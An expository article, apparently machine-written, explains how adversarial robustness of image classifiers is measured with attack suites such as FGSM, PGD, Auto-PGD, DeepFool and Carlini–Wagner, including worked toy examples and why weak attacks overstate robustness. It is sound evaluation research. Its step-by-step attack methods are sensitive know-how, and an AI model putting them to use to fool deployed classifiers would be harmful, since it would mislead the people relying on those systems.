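# Attack suites for measuring the adversarial robustness of classifiers

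## What robust accuracy is and why one attack cannot measure it

An attack suite is a set of algorithms that each try to make a classifier err by changing its input slightly. Researchers use it to measure adversarial robustness, which is how well a classifier keeps giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input. The usual result is a single percentage called robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly both before and after every attack in the suite. Image classifiers are the main case because the methods and nearly all the evidence come from them. These programs, now mostly neural networks, give each picture one label from a fixed list.

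Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network mislabel a picture by adding a change too faint to notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, a term that now covers any input changed within allowed limits so that the model misclassifies it. Random noise is far less harmful. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in one of their small networks, while adversarial changes averaging 0.058 made the same network misclassify every image. So a model can have high clean accuracy (the share of unchanged test inputs that it classifies correctly) and classify noisy inputs correctly, yet misclassify every input when someone searches for changes that cause errors.

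### Threat models, norms and budgets

A robust accuracy figure means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

Attacks are usually untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label. Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, the rates at which the model's output changes with each input value. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. Evaluators mostly assume white-box access because a model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box one, and the reverse does not hold.

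Capabilities come down to how far the attacker may move the input. A norm turns a change, which for an image is a long list of numbers, into one number for its size:

- ℓ0 counts the pixels that differ, however large the difference.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

The budget, ε, is the largest change that the threat model allows in the chosen norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, has made a few values customary. It sets ε at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

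Colour values have 256 levels, so 8/255 lets an attacker shift every value in the image by up to eight levels. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can shift all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by a little over two levels each, or shift a single value by half its range.

The budgets are small so that the image keeps its true label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. Small norm-bounded changes cover only a narrow part of what real attackers do. Carlini and colleagues defend testing against them as a minimum, because a classifier that fails is almost certainly not robust to more realistic attacks, although passing does not imply that it is.

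### True robust accuracy

With the norm and budget settled, the quantity of interest has an exact definition. Let the test set hold n images x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ, and let f(x) be the label that the model gives to x. The true robust accuracy is

$$R^{*}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\,\big]$$

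where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, and where x + δ must still be a valid image. An image contributes only if no allowed change whatever breaks it. At ε = 0 the formula gives the clean accuracy.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent definition of robust accuracy. Let d*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify x, with d*(x) = 0 if the model is already wrong. The true robust accuracy at ε is then the share of images with d*(x) > ε.

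### A classifier with two inputs

A toy case makes these distances concrete. Take a classifier with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the score

s = 3·x1 − 4·x2 + 1.

At the point (0.6, 0.35) the score is 1.8 − 1.4 + 1 = 1.4. The classifier is correct on this point as long as the score is positive, so an attacker has to lower it by 1.4. Lowering x1 reduces the score by three times the change in x1, and raising x2 reduces it by four times the change in x2.

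In ℓ∞ the attacker may move both inputs by up to ε. The best move lowers x1 by ε and raises x2 by ε, so the score falls by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε and reaches zero at ε = 1.4/7 = 0.2. In ℓ2 the best direction is perpendicular to the boundary, the line on which the score is zero. The score falls by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of length in that direction, so the distance is 1.4/5 = 0.28. In ℓ1 the best move changes only x2, the input with the larger weight, which gives a distance of 1.4/4 = 0.35. In ℓ0 changing one input is enough, since raising x2 alone to 0.7 brings the score to zero.

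| Norm | Distance from (0.6, 0.35) to the boundary | Point reached |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1.4/7 = 0.2 | (0.4, 0.55) |
| ℓ2 | 1.4/5 = 0.28 | (0.432, 0.574) |
| ℓ1 | 1.4/4 = 0.35 | (0.6, 0.7) |
| ℓ0 | 1 input | (0.6, 0.7), among others |

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general rule for an input's distance to the decision boundary. The ℓ2 distance is the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weights, and the ℓ∞ distance is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a linear classifier these distances are exact, provided the boundary point reached is a valid input, so true robust accuracy can be calculated without a search.

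### Why nobody can compute it for a large network

Many neural networks are only piecewise linear. They are often built from ReLUs, which pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once it is fixed which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is a linear function much like the toy score, but n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Their verifier ruled out enough patterns to handle aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, ten times the size that earlier tools could manage, but image classifiers have far more ReLUs. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) still describes complete verification as limited in scale.

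Testing every allowed image is also infeasible. At 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 levels, so there can be up to 17^3072 allowed images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Random sampling is unreliable because failures may be extremely rare. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials, which a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching.

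### What a failed attack leaves open

Evaluators look for adversarial examples using attacks, which are search procedures that follow some heuristic. If an attack succeeds, the model is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on the changed image. If it fails, there may be no adversarial example, or the heuristic may have missed one.

The toy classifier shows how easily the second thing happens. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 needed, an attack that can change only x1 does no better than (0.35, 0.35). The score there is still 0.65, so the attack finds no error. Yet (0.35, 0.6) is within the same budget and has a score of −0.35.

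Measured robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the attacks actually run failed to break. Every image that is truly robust survives every attack, and some images that are not robust may survive as well, so

measured robust accuracy ≥ true robust accuracy.

The accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. This holds only if both values refer to the same images, since a sample of 1,000 can by chance be harder than the full test set, and if the model is deterministic. When a model's predictions are randomized, one wrong prediction is not enough to show that the attack succeeds on an image.

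The bound can be very loose. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap obscurity. When counting errors, this is measured robust accuracy minus true robust accuracy. Nobody can compute it exactly, but it is at least as large as the drop in accuracy under a stronger attack. PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classification, kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under its original evaluation, but less than 10% under their attack. A denoising defence on ImageNet fell from 75% to 0%. They found no such collapse from the 47% accuracy of an adversarially trained network, which learns from adversarial examples generated during training. Before the stronger attack, both of the other defences had appeared more robust than this network.

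Certified methods use a verifier to compute, for each image, a guaranteed minimum for the correct class's lead over the other classes. As *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains, a positive minimum proves that no allowed change can make the classifier mislabel the image. With incomplete verifiers, which need less compute, a negative minimum proves nothing, so the share of certified images is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. According to Croce and colleagues, this bound is often much too low.

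### Is there an error within ε, or how far is the nearest one?

Attacks differ in the problem they try to solve. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for any misclassification within it. In practice it tries to make the model's loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat several earlier attacks as attempts at this one maximisation, and concede that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the worst example. A minimum-norm attack takes no budget. It looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

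$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq y$$

If attacks gave exact answers, solving the second problem would also solve the first, because an error exists within ε exactly when d*(x) ≤ ε. The toy point has d*(x) = 0.2, so it is safe at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and broken at 0.25. Real attacks return only an upper bound on d*(x). An attack that could change only x1 would return 1.4/3, or about 0.47, and anyone relying on that figure would wrongly call the point safe at 0.25.

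One run of a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for every image. The evaluator can then count how many distances exceed 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and plot the whole robustness curve, which shows measured robust accuracy against ε. One run of a fixed-budget attack gives a single point on that curve. Getting the rest requires either a new run for each budget or, as Carlini and colleagues suggest, a binary search over ε for each image. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), a software library of attacks, converts simple fixed-budget methods into minimum-norm ones in much this way, by searching for the smallest step that works.

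Papers often report results from fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks side by side in different units. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) gives accuracy under two fixed-budget attacks at budgets from 0 to 0.4 on MNIST, in steps of 0.01, but only the mean ℓ2 distance for a minimum-norm attack. The mean distance does not determine robust accuracy. Two images with distances 0.1 and 0.9 have the same mean as two with 0.5 and 0.5, but at a budget of 0.3 robust accuracy is 50% for the first pair and 100% for the second.

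### The classic battery

Five attacks recur in evaluations and make up the battery that the following sections examine:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every input value once by ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of that kind and returns to the allowed region whenever it leaves it.
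- DeepFool treats the model as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the change together with a penalty on the logits, the raw class scores, that pushes the model towards a wrong class.
- Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, more and more of them, until the model errs.

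FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, and the other three look for a small change. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) still uses four of the five (all but the noise) as its test set.

Evaluators began to combine attacks because single attacks kept failing on models that others could break. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of a first copy, had cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) then broke such networks on 100% of images with new attacks. Carlini and colleagues note that no attack is universally strongest, because each makes assumptions about the model. Some defences cause gradient masking, where the model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples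 remain. Testing these defences may require an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence.

In 2017, Rauber and colleagues recommended running as many attacks as possible and keeping, for each image, the smallest change that any of them found. The equivalent for robust accuracy is the per-image worst case, which counts an image as broken if at least one attack breaks it. Adding an attack can then lower the measured accuracy but never raise it, so on the same images a suite's figure is at least as close to the true one as the figure from its best single attack.

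## FGSM and PGD, the attacks that search within a fixed budget

FGSM and PGD raise the model's loss by following its gradient with respect to the input. FGSM takes one step and PGD takes many. The loss is normally cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct class y. It is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and it grows as p_y falls.

### FGSM solves a linear version of the problem

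Nobody can find the exact maximum of a large network's loss, so Goodfellow and colleagues maximised a linear approximation instead. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the unchanged image x. For a small change δ,

$$L(x+\delta,\,y)\approx L(x,y)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

An ℓ∞ budget limits each δᵢ to the range from −ε to ε, whatever the others are. Each term of the sum therefore has its own best choice, which is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. Written for all inputs at once, this is FGSM:

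$$\delta=\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

The approximate loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries, the largest increase possible within the budget. The attack requires one gradient computation, and the attacker then clips any pixel value outside the valid range.

On the two-input classifier, with score s = 3·x1 − 4·x2 + 1, the loss grows as the score falls, so its gradient is negative for x1 and positive for x2. A step of 0.21 in the direction of the gradient's sign moves the point from (0.6, 0.35), where the score is 1.4, to (0.39, 0.56), where it is 1.17 − 2.24 + 1 = −0.07. The score is now negative, so the classifier misclassifies the point. Because this classifier is linear, FGSM is exact and finds an error at every budget above 0.2, the point's true distance from the decision boundary.

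FGSM lowers the score of a linear classifier with n inputs and an average absolute weight of m by εmn, so the drop grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why faint changes to many pixels can overturn a prediction. In their test of a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Because FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the budget for such a model, the remaining 1% is its true robust accuracy at that budget, not just an upper bound.

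Ordinary deep networks are close enough to linear for a single step to greatly reduce their accuracy. At the same budget, FGSM made a maxout network, which is piecewise linear, misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits.

### Where a single step goes wrong

The gradient describes the loss only very close to the image, but FGSM takes a single large step to the edge of the allowed region. If the loss surface curves along the way, the step can end at an image the model still classifies correctly.

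In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with budgets from 2 to 128 colour levels. FGSM halved the accuracy of an Inception v3 network at 2 levels, but accuracy barely changed between 2 and 32 levels. Any change that fits a budget of 2 also fits a budget of 32, so a larger budget can't make fewer images breakable, and the flat accuracy shows that FGSM makes poor use of the larger budget. An iterative version of the attack beat FGSM at every budget below 48.

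A small change to the toy classifier shows the mechanism. Suppose the score falls slightly as x1 rises from 0.59 to 0.61 and behaves as before everywhere else. At x1 = 0.6, the gradient now has the wrong sign for x1. FGSM with ε = 0.21 therefore moves to (0.81, 0.56), where the score is 2.43 − 2.24 + 1 = 1.19, and finds no error, even though (0.39, 0.56) is still an adversarial example.

### How training on FGSM produces such surfaces

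Such ripples arise in practice when developers use FGSM for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images, and its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This drop is hard to interpret because, as *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) pointed out, this kind of training only lowers the loss at the one point that the attack returns. The loss there may be low because it is low throughout the allowed region, or because the loss surface curves so sharply around each image that the gradient leads the attack to a harmless point.

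They found clear signs of the curvature in an Inception v3 network trained on a one-step attack closely related to FGSM. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.13 on an ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 on the adversarially trained network. The average gradient was larger after adversarial training, so the surface had not gone flat. One-step changes computed on the trained network itself made it misclassify 26.6% of images, while changes computed on a different, undefended network made it misclassify 36.3%. An attacker with full access should never do worse than one without, so the white-box attack was clearly far from the best available. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient, to get away from the curved region, made the one-step attack considerably stronger.

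In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks on one-step attacks with a budget of 8/255, then tested them using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Same, with a step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
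| Same, with a step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues called the collapse to zero "catastrophic overfitting", and it happens abruptly. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed one FGSM training run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the training data, while the network still resisted FGSM. Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the fall took only 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose during the collapse. *SORA* (2026) describes the same pattern as a common hazard of one-step training and lists several families of remedies, including random starts and step sizes that adapt during training.

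A classifier can therefore have high accuracy under FGSM and still have a true robust accuracy of zero. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* treats FGSM only as a minimum check.

### PGD step by step

PGD recomputes the gradient as it goes, so that a misleading direction at the clean image need not decide the outcome. In ℓ∞ the procedure is:

1. Choose a random starting change δ, with every entry between −ε and ε.
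2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α·sign(g) to δ, where the step size α is normally smaller than ε.
4. Project δ back into the allowed region: cut every entry back to the range from −ε to ε, and every pixel of x + δ to the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from a new random δ, and count the image as broken if any run finds a misclassified point.

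Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta,\,y)\big)$$

where Π_ε stands for the projection. In ℓ2 the attacker steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks any change longer than ε to length ε. With 100 steps and 5 restarts, an image costs up to 500 gradient computations, against one for FGSM.

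Before the procedure was called PGD, Kurakin and colleagues introduced its core as the basic iterative method, which uses the same signed steps and clipping but starts from the clean image and runs once. They changed each pixel value by one level per step and used enough steps for the attack to reach the edge of the allowed region, for example 10 steps at a budget of 8 levels. Evaluators now use the term PGD for the version that adds the random start and the restarts.

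The rippled toy classifier shows how much these additions help. Starting from (0.6, 0.35) with steps of 0.05 and a budget of 0.21, the basic iterative method first moves x1 up to 0.65, where the gradient has its normal sign again, and then back to 0.6. It keeps alternating between these two values, and the score never drops below 0.56. A random start gets past the ripple about 76% of the time, either because it begins on the far side or because a step jumps over. With five independent starts, the chance that all five fail is less than one in a thousand.

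PGD's extra computation helps only where the surface curves, so on the original toy classifier without the ripple, PGD ends at exactly the point FGSM reaches in one step.

### The min-max argument

Mądry and colleagues gave PGD its standing by placing it inside a definition of what robust training should achieve:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

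For a fixed network, the attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the worst allowed change to the input, while the developer solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters θ that keep the loss low even under that change. If the developer could solve the inner problem exactly and drive the whole expression close to zero, no attack within the budget would succeed. FGSM training solves the inner maximum poorly, so the resulting network can have a low training loss and no robustness.

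This approach depends on how well PGD solves the inner problem. The loss has many local maxima, and PGD could keep stopping at poor ones. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at distinct points, and their changes to the image were nearly at right angles to each other, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using gradients of the loss would not find much better maxima, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They conceded that there could be isolated, much higher maxima that gradient methods would rarely find.

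Their own test results support a weaker reading of the conjecture. On their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD fell from 93.2% with 40 steps and one run to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Accuracy did not collapse, but it depended on how many steps and restarts the attack used. The conjecture also concerns only how well an attack maximises a given loss, not whether that loss is a good guide to misclassification.

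### Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size

An evaluator who runs PGD must choose the number of steps and their size, and bad choices can make a weak model look strong. In Pan's experiment, a network kept 86% accuracy against PGD with three steps of 2/255, although ten-step PGD broke it almost completely. Three such steps can move a pixel value by at most 6/255 from where it starts, which is less than the budget of 8/255. This network's gradients were misleading in the region close to the image.

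Running PGD for more steps does not make up for a bad step size. Croce and Hein (2020) observed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and that extremely small steps give no better final results. The best step size also varies from model to model. With 100 steps and 5 restarts, they measured a robust accuracy of 44.45% on a CIFAR-10 network by Shafahi and colleagues using steps of ε/10, and 48.83% using steps of 2ε. On a network by Zhang and Wang, they measured 67.38% with ε/10 and 57.31% with 2ε. An evaluator who chose ε/10 based on the first network would therefore overstate the second network's robustness by about ten percentage points.

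A step of 2ε can move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Croce and Hein suggest that steps this large work best on models whose gradients are unreliable, where the attack becomes a kind of informed random search. The rippled toy classifier behaves this way. Steps of 0.005 cannot cross the ripple, so every run that starts with x1 above 0.59 (just over half of them) gets stuck. With steps of 0.42 (2ε), every run succeeds. On smoother models, steps of 2ε keep overshooting the best points.

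*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks and found that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results. Many implementations return only the last point they reached, even if an earlier one was better.

### When the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes

PGD can also fail with a perfectly good step size because cross-entropy gives it nothing to follow. A network turns its logits z into probabilities by p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the input is

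$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the model is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so every coefficient in this formula is close to 0. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because FGSM and PGD in ℓ∞ use only the sign of the gradient. But computers round sufficiently small numbers to zero. When the gradient is rounded to zero, its sign is also zero, and the attack step leaves the input unchanged.

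A developer can make the computed gradient zero without changing any prediction by multiplying all logits by a large constant. Suppose the toy score is the correct class's lead over the only other class. At a score of 1.4, the wrong class has a probability of 0.20, and the gradient is −0.20 times (3, −4), or about (−0.59, 0.79). If the score is multiplied by 1,000, the boundary is still 0.2 away, but the probability of the wrong class falls to about exp(−1400), which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. Starting from this point, FGSM and PGD compute a gradient of (0, 0) and find no error at any budget.

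Croce and Hein showed the same thing on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images with ε = 0.031, first on the network as published and then with its logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the published network, the attack was ineffective because the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the attack work, and the measured accuracy fell substantially. The division doesn't change any predicted label, so the first test had overestimated the network's robustness.

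### Losses that follow the decision

Even when its gradient is usable, cross-entropy is an imperfect objective for an attacker because it depends only on the probability of the correct class, while an error requires another class to overtake it. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, illustrate this with two changed versions of one CIFAR-10-style image, both within 8/255 of the original. The version with the higher loss fails to fool the model because the correct class, though down to 30%, is still ahead of all nine wrong classes, the largest of which has 20%. The version with the lower loss succeeds because a single wrong class has 57%, while the correct class has 35%.

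The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced for their attack, compares the two classes that matter:

$$\text{margin}=\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y$$

It is positive exactly when the model errs. It does not involve probabilities, so they cannot saturate, but it still grows or shrinks with the scale of the logits, and an extreme rescaling could in principle still disturb it. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, which divides the margin by the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit:

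$$\text{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Multiplying all logits by a constant changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. For a correctly classified image it lies between −1 and 0. The denominator favours changes that bring one wrong class level with the correct one while the third class stays behind. The logits that Liu and colleagues list give these values for their two images:

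| | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct class | 1.438 | 2.864 |
| Largest wrong logit | 1.036 | 3.367 |
| Third-largest logit overall | 0.314 | −0.371 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Margin loss | −0.402 | 0.503 |
| DLR loss | −0.36 | 0.13 |

Only cross-entropy ranks the failed attempt above the successful one.

The choice of loss matters more for some models than for others. Croce and Hein ran the same PGD attack, with steps of ε/4, on networks from many papers. Their results for four CIFAR-10 networks, from Mądry et al., Zhang and Xu, Atzmon et al., and Pang et al., show the range. All budgets are about 8/255.

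| Network | Clean | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.83% | 45.82% | 46.30% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25% | 71.42% | 66.61% | 56.77% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 78.94% | 40.28% | 51.99% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 85.73% | 0.54% | 0.47% |

On Mądry's network, the three losses agree to within 1.5 points, and cross-entropy is slightly stronger than the other two. On Pang's, an evaluator who used only cross-entropy would report 86% robust accuracy for a network with practically no robustness. All three attacks are PGD, so describing a network as "robust to PGD" is incomplete without the loss. Across 43 models, using the best version of PGD for each loss, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Croce and Hein therefore preferred DLR, although the Atzmon row shows that it can be weaker at a particular step size.

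### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) so that the evaluator sets only the number of iterations, not the step size. The attack begins with steps of 2ε, which let it move widely through the allowed region, and halves the step size when progress stalls. Each update also includes momentum, combining three quarters of the newly computed move with one quarter of the previous one.

The decision to halve falls at fixed checkpoints. With 100 iterations these come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack has a long period of exploration and then reconsiders more and more often. At a checkpoint it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

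- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.

After halving its step size, the attack returns to the point with the highest loss found so far and continues from there. If it halves the step at every opportunity, the step shrinks from 2ε to ε/128. PGD with a fixed step cannot combine a wide search with a fine one, and it always continues from its current point, even if it found a better one earlier.

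Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six settings of PGD on 43 published models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The six settings used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum, and every attack had 100 iterations and 5 restarts. Auto-PGD gave a lower accuracy than the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss. This is a demanding comparison because the best setting can differ between models, and an evaluator would not know in advance which to pick.

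The average gains were modest. The table compares Auto-PGD with the single PGD setting that most often gave the lowest accuracy, which used momentum and steps of ε/4.

| Average robust accuracy, 43 models | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

In the model-by-model results for cross-entropy, momentum with steps of 2ε was marginally the strongest fixed setting, with an average robust accuracy of about 54.7%. Auto-PGD's average was about 0.7 points lower. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average by four to five and a half points, so most of the overestimation of robustness on these models came from the loss rather than the step size. On individual models, though, the step size could change the result by ten points or more.

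Auto-PGD did worse than plain PGD mainly on models where steps of 2ε worked best. On Zhang and Wang's network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 62.03%, while plain PGD with steps of 2ε reduced it to 57.31%. Croce and Hein attribute these cases to gradient masking, which makes gradients misleading and so limits the benefit of a better step-size schedule.

### What evaluators use now

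Since those comparisons in 2020, Auto-PGD has become a standard tool, mostly as part of AutoAttack, the suite in which Croce and Hein combined it with two other attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still relies on AutoAttack. Some evaluators shorten the suite to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and with DLR for 40 iterations instead of 100, alongside one attack that needs no gradients, and acknowledges that its accuracies are about 0.5% higher than on the RobustBench leaderboard as a result. That difference is acceptable when comparing models tested in the same way, but not when comparing them with leaderboard figures.

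Plain PGD is still common where speed matters more than the last percentage point of precision. In the fast-training benchmark that Pan uses, developers run ten-step PGD after every pass through the training data to decide which version of the network to keep, and use AutoAttack only for the final result.

Newer attacks keep PGD's signed steps and projection but change the objective they maximise. The SDM attack of Liu and colleagues first lowers the probability of the correct class, then switches to a loss that also pushes down competing wrong classes so that one wrong class can overtake the correct one. In their experiments, SDM was stronger than the earlier gradient attacks, including Auto-PGD, so accuracies measured with Auto-PGD can still be too high.

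## DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, the attacks that look for the smallest change

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest change that causes an error, with no preset limit on its size. DeepFool finds a rough answer quickly, while Carlini–Wagner is slow but, with good settings, usually gets much closer to the true minimum.

### DeepFool step by step

For a linear classifier with two classes, score s and weights w, the shortest ℓ2 route to the boundary is

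$$r=-\frac{s}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

On the two-input classifier, s = 1.4 and w = (3, −4), so ‖w‖² = 25 and r = −0.056 · (3, −4) = (−0.168, 0.224). This change has an ℓ2 length of 0.28 and moves the input exactly onto the boundary.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues apply the same formula repeatedly to networks with many classes:

1. At the current point, compute how far the predicted class leads each other class, and the gradient of each lead.
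2. Divide each lead by the Euclidean length of its gradient. This gives the distance to that class's boundary if the network were linear.
3. Move to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. Repeat from the new point until the label changes.
5. Lengthen the total change by 2%, because the moves tend to end on the boundary instead of beyond it.

On the toy classifier the 2% overshoot brings the score to −0.028 and the length to about 0.286.

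DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds. On a small MNIST network it took 110 milliseconds per image, while the optimisation attack of Szegedy and colleagues took over 4 seconds and found slightly larger changes.

DeepFool is fast, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that it is greedy and may miss the smallest change. Each move starts from the current point, so a poor first move remains part of the total change, and the attack stops at the first error without looking for a closer one.

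### A distance is valid only in its own norm

DeepFool's change to the toy point is the shortest possible in ℓ2, but its largest entry is 0.224. An evaluator with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.21 would therefore record a failed attack and count the point as robust, even though FGSM breaks it within that budget. The error comes from judging the change by its ℓ∞ norm when DeepFool minimised its ℓ2 norm.

The remedy is to run the version of the attack made for the norm being tested. The ℓ∞ version of DeepFool moves every input by the same amount. On the toy point that amount is 0.2, or 0.204 with the overshoot, which is within the budget.

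The mismatch gets much worse with more inputs. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A change found in one norm is also an adversarial example in another if it fits the budget there, but failing to find such a change is not evidence that none exists.

The choice of norm also affects comparisons between attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the average change that DeepFool and FGSM needed on four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. FGSM's changes were 3.5 to 5.2 times as large as DeepFool's in ℓ2, but only 1.9 to 3 times as large in ℓ∞, the norm FGSM is designed for. Even the smaller gap is partly due to the set-up, because FGSM used one ε for all images, chosen so that 90% were misclassified, while DeepFool found a separate distance for each.

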